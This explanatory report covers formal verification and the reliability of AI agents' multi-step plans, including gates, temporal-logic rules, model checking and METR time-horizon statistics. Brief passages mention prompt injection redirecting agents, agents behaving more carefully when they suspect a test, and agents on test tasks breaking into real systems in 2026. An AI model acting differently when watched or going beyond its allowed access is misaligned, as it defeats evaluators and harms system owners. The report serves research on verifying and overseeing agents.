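# Formal verification of multi-step planning in AI agents: what it can and cannot prove

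## Agents, plans and proofs: the basic ideas

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Companies use it where faults are expensive, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as examples. A well-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the machine-checked proof of the whole kernel as a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

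An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with tools that act on the world, for example by sending messages, editing files or moving money. Many of these actions are hard to undo, so people who deploy agents would like proofs about how agents behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies that work towards this, from a search in May 2026. It found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

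### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An ordinary program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes it to the language model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

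A trace is the record of the actions an agent took and the states it passed through in one run. A rule about the agent's conduct is a condition on its traces.

The language model only produces text. An action it proposes takes effect only when the surrounding program carries out the call. Before that happens, another program, called a gate, can allow, block or replace the action.

### Plans fixed in advance and plans made step by step

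A plan is a sequence of actions intended to reach a goal. The whole sequence can be fixed before the first action or built one action at a time. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a similar distinction between workflows, in which language models and tools follow predefined paths in code, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps.

In the common step-by-step pattern, called ReAct, the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the observation and repeats. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) compares this pattern with plan-then-execute designs. A ReAct agent can adapt immediately when a tool returns something unexpected, but it has no overall plan for the task and can get stuck repeating a failed call. A fixed plan is more rigid, which is useful for proofs because a verifier can examine the plan before the agent acts.

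Fixing the plan can also help protect an agent from prompt injection, which is text planted in an email or web page to change what the agent does. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes designs in which a language model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any outside data. Planted text can still end up in the program's variables, but it cannot add steps or change their order. These designs have so far worked only in simple settings, with a small set of actions whose side effects are known beforehand.

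An agent does not always follow its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three language models write plans and then giving each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. A run counted as faithful if the declared steps occurred in the declared order, even with other actions in between. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 12% to 68% of runs were faithful. Longer plans were followed less often. On a software repair benchmark, one model kept to about 22% of its plans with four or five steps and about 6% of those with eight to ten. A proof about a plan therefore applies to the agent's behavior only if something makes the agent follow the plan or checks its actions separately.

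### An assistant with three rules

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an example small enough to reason about by hand. An assistant acts for one user through two tools, one that sends an email to an address and one that transfers an amount of money to a recipient. The assistant has three rules.

- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never let the day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a cap, c.
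- P3: once the user revokes access, send nothing further.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices and notify each supplier. In a harmless trace, the assistant might read the inbox, transfer $300 to a printing company, and email the company a confirmation. If the user revokes access just after the transfer, sending the same email violates P3.

A program can check P2 by keeping running totals and P3 by recording one event. P1 is harder to check because whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning. For that, a gate has to use a judge, a classifier that is often a language model. The judge can flag a harmless email or miss a harmful one.

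### What a proof claims

Formal verification claims are usually written M ⊨ φ, which reads "M satisfies φ". M is a model, a mathematical description of the system. The Greek letter φ (phi) is the specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. The claim covers every behaviour of M, whereas a test covers only one. Wing points out that nobody can finish testing a very large or infinite set of behaviours one by one.

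Few systems run in isolation, so Wing adds a description E of the environment and writes E, M ⊨ P, where P is the property. In this report, the full claim is A, M ⊨ φ, meaning that the model M satisfies the property φ under the assumptions A. These assumptions are everything the proof takes for granted, mainly the environment model, which is the formal description of the world, the tools and the other actors.

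*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a trace on which the property fails. Engineers often find the counterexample more useful than the verdict because it shows them what to repair.

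The assistant example shows how much depends on each input. Suppose P2 sets a cap of $500 and M is a short fixed program. For each invoice, the program looks up what it has already sent to that recipient today, adds the new amount, and makes the transfer only if the sum is at most $500. A contains three assumptions: the clock gives the right date, the transfer tool moves the requested amount exactly once, and nothing else spends the assistant's money. The proof is short. Every total is zero at the start of the day, and a transfer goes ahead only if it leaves the recipient's total at or below $500, so no total passes the cap, however many invoices arrive and whatever they contain.

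If M is changed so that a language model chooses each action in a loop, the old proof no longer applies, because nothing guarantees that the model will make the comparison. One repair is to move the comparison into a gate and let M be the agent and the gate together. The proof then works again without any assumption about how the language model behaves, but it needs a new assumption that the agent can reach the transfer tool only through the gate.

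The property φ may also fail to express what the user wanted. The user may have wanted a limit on the day's total spending, but P2 limits each recipient separately, so ten recipients can receive $500 each and $5,000 can leave the account without any violation. The proof of P2 is still correct, but it doesn't establish a limit on total spending.

Changing A is the least visible of these. Suppose the connection drops, the transfer tool retries, and the bank pays twice while the program records one payment. The supplier now has $1,000, but the recorded total is $500. M still satisfies φ under A, but the real transfer tool does not behave as A describes. A clock that jumped forward to tomorrow would cause a similar error, because it would reset every total to zero. Ray writes a trusted clock into the rule itself.

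With P1, the judge is part of A. One can prove outright that the gate never lets through an email to an unapproved recipient that the judge has flagged. Concluding that no personal data leaves also requires assuming that the judge never misses any, and no one can prove that about a classifier of meaning the way one proves that a sum is correct.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* identifies the main difference between ordinary software and AI systems as the fact that ordinary software is correct relative to a fixed and known machine, while AI systems act in environments that their designers only partly know. One response is to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Seshia and colleagues also propose choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs, so that it can detect when they no longer hold and the proof no longer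 applies.

### Safety and liveness

The assistant's three rules all forbid something. A user also wants the invoices paid, which is a different kind of requirement. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of both kinds. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state is repeated forever) and a property as the set of acceptable sequences.

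A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, a set of executions P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to an execution in P. For example, if the assistant sends an email after revocation, it violates the property at that step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies P. For example, "every transfer is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property. If a transfer has no confirmation after an hour, one may still come, so no finite trace can refute the property. Adding a deadline, as in "every transfer is followed by a confirmation within 24 hours", makes it a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible in a finite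 trace.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, as with the running totals above. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that shrinks as the system makes progress and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of unpaid invoices.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those that are in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in S but outside P. Removing these continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains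 P, which contradicts the choice of S.

For agents, this means that safety alone can be easy to prove. An assistant that does nothing satisfies P1, P2 and P3. A gate that blocks every action would also keep all three rules, but the invoices would stay unpaid.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. Linear temporal logic, the version most common in work on agents, describes one trace at a time. It uses symbols to combine simple statements that are true or false at each step. For the assistant, let *email* be true at a step that sends an email, *personal* when that email contains personal data, *approved* when its recipient is on the list, and *revoke* when the user revokes access.

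| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |
| p → q | if p is true, then q is true |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step ("globally") |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step ("finally") |

P1 becomes:

G ((email ∧ personal) → approved)

At every step, if the assistant sends an email and the email contains personal data, then the recipient is on the approved list.

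P3 becomes:

G (revoke → G ¬email)

If the user revokes access at any step, the assistant sends no email from that step on. The inner G extends the ban to the end of the trace. Without it, the formula would forbid an email only at the step where access is revoked.

The liveness example uses F and two more simple statements, *transfer* and *confirm*: G (transfer → F confirm). P2 needs arithmetic, which plain temporal logic lacks, so Ray keeps the totals with a separate counter for each pair of recipient and day.

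Plans and real runs end, so Dantas and colleagues interpret such formulas over finite traces. On a finished run, "finally" means "before the end", and a transfer without a confirmation counts as a failure. While the run is still going, an observer cannot tell whether the confirmation will come. Dantas and colleagues also use "safety property" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider do, for any temporal formula of this sort.

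A specification written as a formula can be used in several ways. Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a formal model for one that breaks the specification. Theorem proving derives the specification from the model and the assumptions by logical steps that a computer checks. Run-time enforcement checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that would break the specification. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by testing whether the trace so far would still comply if the proposed call were added.

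### Verification, validation and assurance

The formula for P3 forbids emails after revocation but permits transfers. Ray's wording is "send nothing further", and a user who has just revoked access would probably mean that to include money. A gate could therefore enforce the formula correctly and still allow a $500 transfer.

The gate passes verification because it meets its specification, but it would probably fail validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes both terms from safety engineering and describes validation as establishing that a specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. A proof alone cannot establish this, because those needs are not written as formulas.

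A short rule can leave much of its detail unstated, as an example from Kamath and colleagues shows. A shop's policy requires its customer-service agent to confirm a user's identity before doing anything else. A formula that required only an earlier identity check would let one customer identify herself and then read another customer's order. Their formula for order details requires that the check succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the person who passed the check.

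In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a system that involves both activities. A language model drafts formal rules from a company's written policy. People then validate the rules by going through the policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding what is missing. For each task, a language model writes a plan, and an automated verifier, Dafny, checks it against the rules before any tool runs. In one example, the plan looks up an airline reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because the policy also requires a check that no flight on the booking has already been flown.

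By default, the agent carrying out the plan can depart from it, so a gate also checks every call. The system also stops the run if a tool returns a result that its formal description rules out, because the proof about the plan relied on that description. On 207 tasks with four language models, He and colleagues recorded no violation of the formal rules, while the other methods they tried complied in at most 93% of cases. These results measure compliance with the rules as formalised, so their usefulness to the airline depends on how well people checked those rules against the policy.

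Assurance is the wider question of whether there is enough reason to rely on the system for a stated use. It draws on verification, validation and evidence other than proof. For the assistant, it would include a proof that the gate enforces P2 and P3, measurements of how often the judge misses personal data, and tests of what the transfer tool does when a connection drops. It would also require asking the user what "send" was supposed to cover. The Singapore Consensus reports that formal verification and related methods cannot currently provide strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems behave. It identifies nearer-term uses in proofs about the code that AI systems write, the software around a model, and the measures that contain the model.

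## Why an agent's behaviour is hard to predict

The proof that a gate keeps transfers under a cap does not depend on how the language model behaves. Proofs about agents often avoid that dependence because nobody can yet reliably predict what an agent will do over a long task. Most of the reasons for this unpredictability are practical and may weaken as models improve, but one is a mathematical limit that better models will not remove.

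### Errors over many steps

If an agent makes an error on 0.1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.999^n, or about 37% for 1,000 steps. ITWeb reported that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, used the same example (rounding to 35%) when launching a product that checks agents' actions against rules. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent could err on only about one step in 100,000.

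The calculation depends on the error rate, but it also assumes that an error on one step doesn't make errors on other steps more likely, and that a single error makes the whole run fail.

An agent that can recover from errors succeeds much more often. Suppose it errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 99% of these errors before they matter. Lasting errors then occur on one step in 10,000, and about 90% of 1,000-step runs succeed, compared with almost none without repairs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of agent runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

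Recovery helps an agent finish its task, but it cannot undo the violation of a safety property such as P3.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose the agent misreads the request in one run out of 100 and then errs on 10% of that run's steps, making about 100 errors, while the other 99 runs contain none. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but 99% of runs are error-free, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent.

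### The constant-hazard model

Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

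Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that each minute of human work in a task carries the same chance of failure, however far the agent has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

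If a task's length is the time it takes a person, doubling the length squares an agent's chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days.

Solving for t gives a horizon of h × ln p / ln 0.5 at any success rate p. For p = 0.99 this is about h/69, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

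The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, but it fits other figures less well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For GPT-5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from its report posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

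Agents seem to do better on longer tasks than the model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those that need four to eight. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, as the model predicts, the second figure would be 21%. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, though, which could explain part of the gap.

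Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k), where h is the agent's 50% horizon. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 greatly shortens the tasks an agent can complete at high success rates.

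| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard (k = 1) | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at that success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

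### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The hazard rate measured across many tasks can fall even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works through any one task. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The agent completes about 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole set, it would complete only 34% of two-hour tasks (58% squared). The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy ones.

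Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a stronger version, that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs. If each task has its own constant hazard, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task with the same hazard once, because both involve two hours at that hazard. If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of the long task than in a second run of the short one, so it is more likely to complete the long task once than the short task twice.

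This method gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's public records of individual runs. It gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard for the five strongest models in the older data release. The newer release gave a similar result for most of the strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. These results assume that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, or at least that runs started at different times are.

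A rising hazard could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely. It could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than expected from the time humans take to do them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly changed as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao proposes running agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

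The newest models are the hardest to place on these curves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

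The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in each version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore better evidence of progress over time than of how reliable an agent will be on a particular job.

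### Different runs of the same task

An agent can succeed at a task and then fail when given the same task again. One reason is that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program that runs it usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable word.

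Even then, runs can differ. Computers round their results when they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server may group its calculations differently from an idle one, and if two words are almost equally probable, the resulting rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

An agent's overall success rate doesn't show how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. The first has a 70% chance of success on each run of every task, while the second always solves seven tasks out of ten and never solves the other three. If a user needs five successes in a row on the same task, the first agent manages this on about 17% of tasks and the second on 70%.

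Researchers measure an agent's consistency with pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate raised to the power k if the runs are independent, but that real results often deviate from this. The usual estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 6/10 for k = 2, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a user who can check the results and discard failures, but a payment agent needs a high pass^k.

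In METR's data, real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, all the runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and a user can reduce it by trying the task a few times first. On the mixed tasks, however, a successful trial does not show that the next run will succeed.

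*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups and uses paired tests to compare versions of an agent task by task. The task-by-task comparison matters when an update makes some tasks reliable and others unreliable but leaves the average unchanged.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest studies of this kind. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents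 afterwards how confident they were.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A single task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A task the agent always fails scores the same as one it always completes, since both outcomes are predictable. Consistency was low for all models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

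The agents tended to use similar kinds of actions across runs, but in varying order. This is a problem for rules about order, such as checking a customer's identity first, because the same actions can follow such a rule in one run and break it in another.

Agents handled failing tools fairly well, but some were sensitive to how a request was worded. For example, an agent might succeed when asked to "cancel my subscription" but fail when asked to "end my plan".

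The agents' own confidence was only partly useful. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their reported confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

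Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Recent models violated rules less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The study tested only one agent design on each of its two benchmarks, so other designs might do better.

### Small differences that grow

The model reads the result of each action before it chooses the next, so a small difference early in a run can change everything after it. Suppose the payment assistant searches the inbox for "invoice" in one run and for "bill" in another. The two searches return different emails, so the assistant pays different suppliers and reads different replies. A gate has a similar effect when it blocks an action, because the agent sees the block and responds to it.

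One mistake by an agent can lead to more. A model may be much less reliable in situations unlike those in its training data, and its own mistake can put it in such a situation. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and then, in the worst case, errs on every step after that. Over 100 steps, it would average about 4.9 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent and the rate stayed at 0.1%. For small error rates, this worst-case average grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long has about four times as many errors.

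Some tasks are hard to divide into independent steps. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Testing each kind of step separately would miss these dependencies.

Listing every possible run of an agent is impractical. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, before counting the different results each action might return. In planning generally, even deciding whether any plan reaches a goal can take an infeasible amount of computation.

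### Tests and real use

A test's success rate measures how an agent performs on the tasks in the test, and real work is usually different. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly allow automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information.

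An agent's success rate can depend heavily on the type of task. In OpenAI's figures from its own research work, agents working on their own succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the software that serves its models. An average over the three would poorly predict the rate for any of them. Success rates can also change quickly, so test results can soon be out of date. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

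Models with high benchmark scores do not always do well at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its benchmark index. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Both sets of tasks depend on judgment, which is hard to score automatically and therefore hard to train for.

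An agent may also behave differently because something in its input, such as an obviously invented company name, suggests that it is being tested. If it is more careful in those cases, the test results will be too favourable. An agent can also mistake a real system for part of a test, and in 2026 agents on test tasks broke into real systems.

### A limit in principle

There is no general method for predicting an agent's behaviour, even if the agent involves no randomness and its designers know its environment completely. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

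Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Outputting zero for some input is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever email a stranger. Suppose one could. Take any program Q, and write a new program that first runs Q with no access to email and then emails a stranger. The new program sends the email if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. In outline, if a method could, one could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite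 of the prediction.

This result applies to an agent that writes and runs code, because the agent can run any program, including Q. A user could ask it to run a program and email a stranger when the program finishes. If the agent complies, predicting whether it will send the email means predicting whether the program will finish.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could follow a deterministic program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. In practice this is infeasible, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

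Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not prevent people from proving properties of a particular program, such as the seL4 kernel or the short payment program.

Restricting what programs can do also helps. If a plan can use only a fixed list of actions and has no unlimited loops, a checker can in principle examine every path through it, given a finite model of what each action can return. Limiting the question to a fixed number of steps has a similar effect. A checker can easily find out whether a deterministic program with known inputs emails anyone within its first 1,000 steps by running it for that long in a sealed copy of its environment.

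A checker can also reject anything it cannot prove safe. Such a checker can be sound, meaning that it never passes a violation if its assumptions hold, but it will reject some harmless programs. The verifier that He and colleagues used on agents' plans works this way. An agent can also supply a proof with the code it writes. Checking a finished proof is a routine calculation, even when finding one is hard.

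A gate avoids the problem of prediction in another way, by checking only the agent's next action.

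## Checking a plan against a formal model

In model checking, a computer visits every state a model can reach and looks for a violation. This is possible for models with a finite number of states, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. Engineers applied model checking to autonomous systems in the 1990s, before agents used language models.

### A small example

Suppose the payment assistant is a fixed program, and the rule to check is P3, which forbids emails after the user revokes access. For each invoice, the program checks that it still has access, transfers the money, and emails the supplier a confirmation. It stops when no invoices are left or when it finds that the user has revoked access. The user can revoke access at any moment but cannot restore it.

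A state of this model consists of the program's position and whether access is on or off. Four positions and two settings give eight states. The program's own transitions are:

| Position | Next step if access is on | Next step if access is off |
|---|---|---|
| Check | go to Transfer, or to Stopped if no invoices are left | go to Stopped |
| Transfer | transfer the money, go to Email | the same |
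| Email | send the email, go to Check | the same |
| Stopped | none | none |

The user adds one more kind of transition. In any state where access is on, the user can switch it off, and the program stays at the same position.

The checker also needs P3 in a form it can search with, so it uses an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and stores just enough information to recognise the forbidden pattern. The automaton for P3 has three states: *clear*, *revoked* and *violated*. A revocation moves it from *clear* to *revoked*, and an email after that moves it to *violated*, where it stays. All other events leave the state unchanged.

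Next, the checker runs the model and the automaton together by searching their product, in which each state is a pair of a model state and an automaton state. There are 8 × 3 = 24 possible pairs. Starting from the initial pair, the checker follows every transition and records each new pair and the transition that led to it.

| Events so far | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Check, on, *clear* |
| 1 | Transfer, on, *clear*; Stopped, on, *clear*; Check, off, *revoked* |
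| 2 | Email, on, *clear*; Transfer, off, *revoked*; Stopped, off, *revoked* |
| 3 | Email, off, *revoked* |
| 4 | Check, off, *violated* |

The last pair is a violation. Following the notes backwards gives a counterexample: the program checks its access and transfers the money, the user revokes access, and the program sends the email, relying on the outdated check.

The repair is to make checking and sending a single step that nothing can interrupt. Adding a second check just before the email would not be enough, because the user could still revoke access between that check and the email. In the repaired model, a program that reaches Email with access off stops without sending. The checker now finds eight reachable pairs, none of them *violated*, so P3 holds in every run of the model. If invoices keep arriving, there are infinitely many possible runs, and these eight pairs cover them all.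 The proof now also assumes that the real mail tool checks and sends in one step.

No finite trace can refute a liveness property, so the checker looks instead for a path into a loop that the system could repeat forever without the required event happening. The repaired assistant fails "every transfer is eventually followed by a confirmation" in this way. If the user revokes access after a transfer, the program stops without sending the confirmation, which the original program always sent. Once the money has gone and access is off, the assistant cannot satisfy both rules, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

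In practice, model checkers build the automaton themselves. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how SPIN, a widely used model checker, does this. SPIN negates a temporal-logic formula and turns the result into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that break the original formula. If the product of this automaton and the model has no accepted run, the formula holds for the model.

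### State explosion

Model checking visits each state once, however many traces pass through it, which saves a lot of work. For example, two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, but they have only 121 combinations of positions.

The number of states still grows very quickly as a model becomes more detailed, because each new part multiplies it. A model that tracks whether each of 20 invoices is unpaid, paid or confirmed has 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Checking P2, the daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, also requires running totals. With ten recipients and totals in whole dollars from $0 to $500, there are 501^10 combinations, or about 10^27. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 32 billion years.

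The main remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out detail that does not affect the property. P2 treats each recipient separately, so the checker can examine one recipient at a time, with 501 possible totals. The model could also drop the amounts and record only whether the total is within the cap. If an abstraction allows every behaviour the original model allows, a proof about the abstraction also holds for the original. But any extra behaviour it allows can cause false alarms. For example, if the simplified model leaves out the program's comparison with the cap, any transfer might seem to exceed it.

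Checkers can also skip orderings that make no difference, such as which of two unrelated suppliers gets paid first. Another method, bounded model checking, searches only traces up to a chosen length. The violation in the original payment program takes four events to appear, so a search limited to three would find nothing wrong. A clean result therefore proves nothing about longer traces unless the limit is high enough to cover every reachable state.

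### How hard planning is

Planning is almost the same search as model checking. A planner searches for a path from the current state to a goal, and a model checker searches for a counterexample to a safety property, which is a path to a violation. Results on how hard planning is therefore also show how hard it can be to tell whether an agent's actions could ever lead to a forbidden state.

In propositional STRIPS planning, a classic form of the planning problem, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false, such as "invoice 7 is paid". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether such a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most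 polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

The result holds even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues studied the case with one of each in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026). This case is known to be NP-hard, but they report that its exact difficulty is still open.

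Some restrictions make planning easier. Bylander (1991) showed in *Complexity Results for Planning* that the problem is only NP-complete if actions can make facts true but never false. In that case, every useful action permanently adds at least one fact, so no plan needs more actions than there are facts. If actions can also undo facts, the shortest plan may be very long. For example, 30 facts can act as the digits of a binary counter, and counting from all zeros to all ones takes more than a billion actions.

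The difficulty arises because a short description can define a very large number of states. Thirty facts, each true or false, give more than a billion. Helmert's (2009) lecture notes, *Computational complexity of classical planning*, point out that planning takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that no known algorithm is polynomial in the length of the description.

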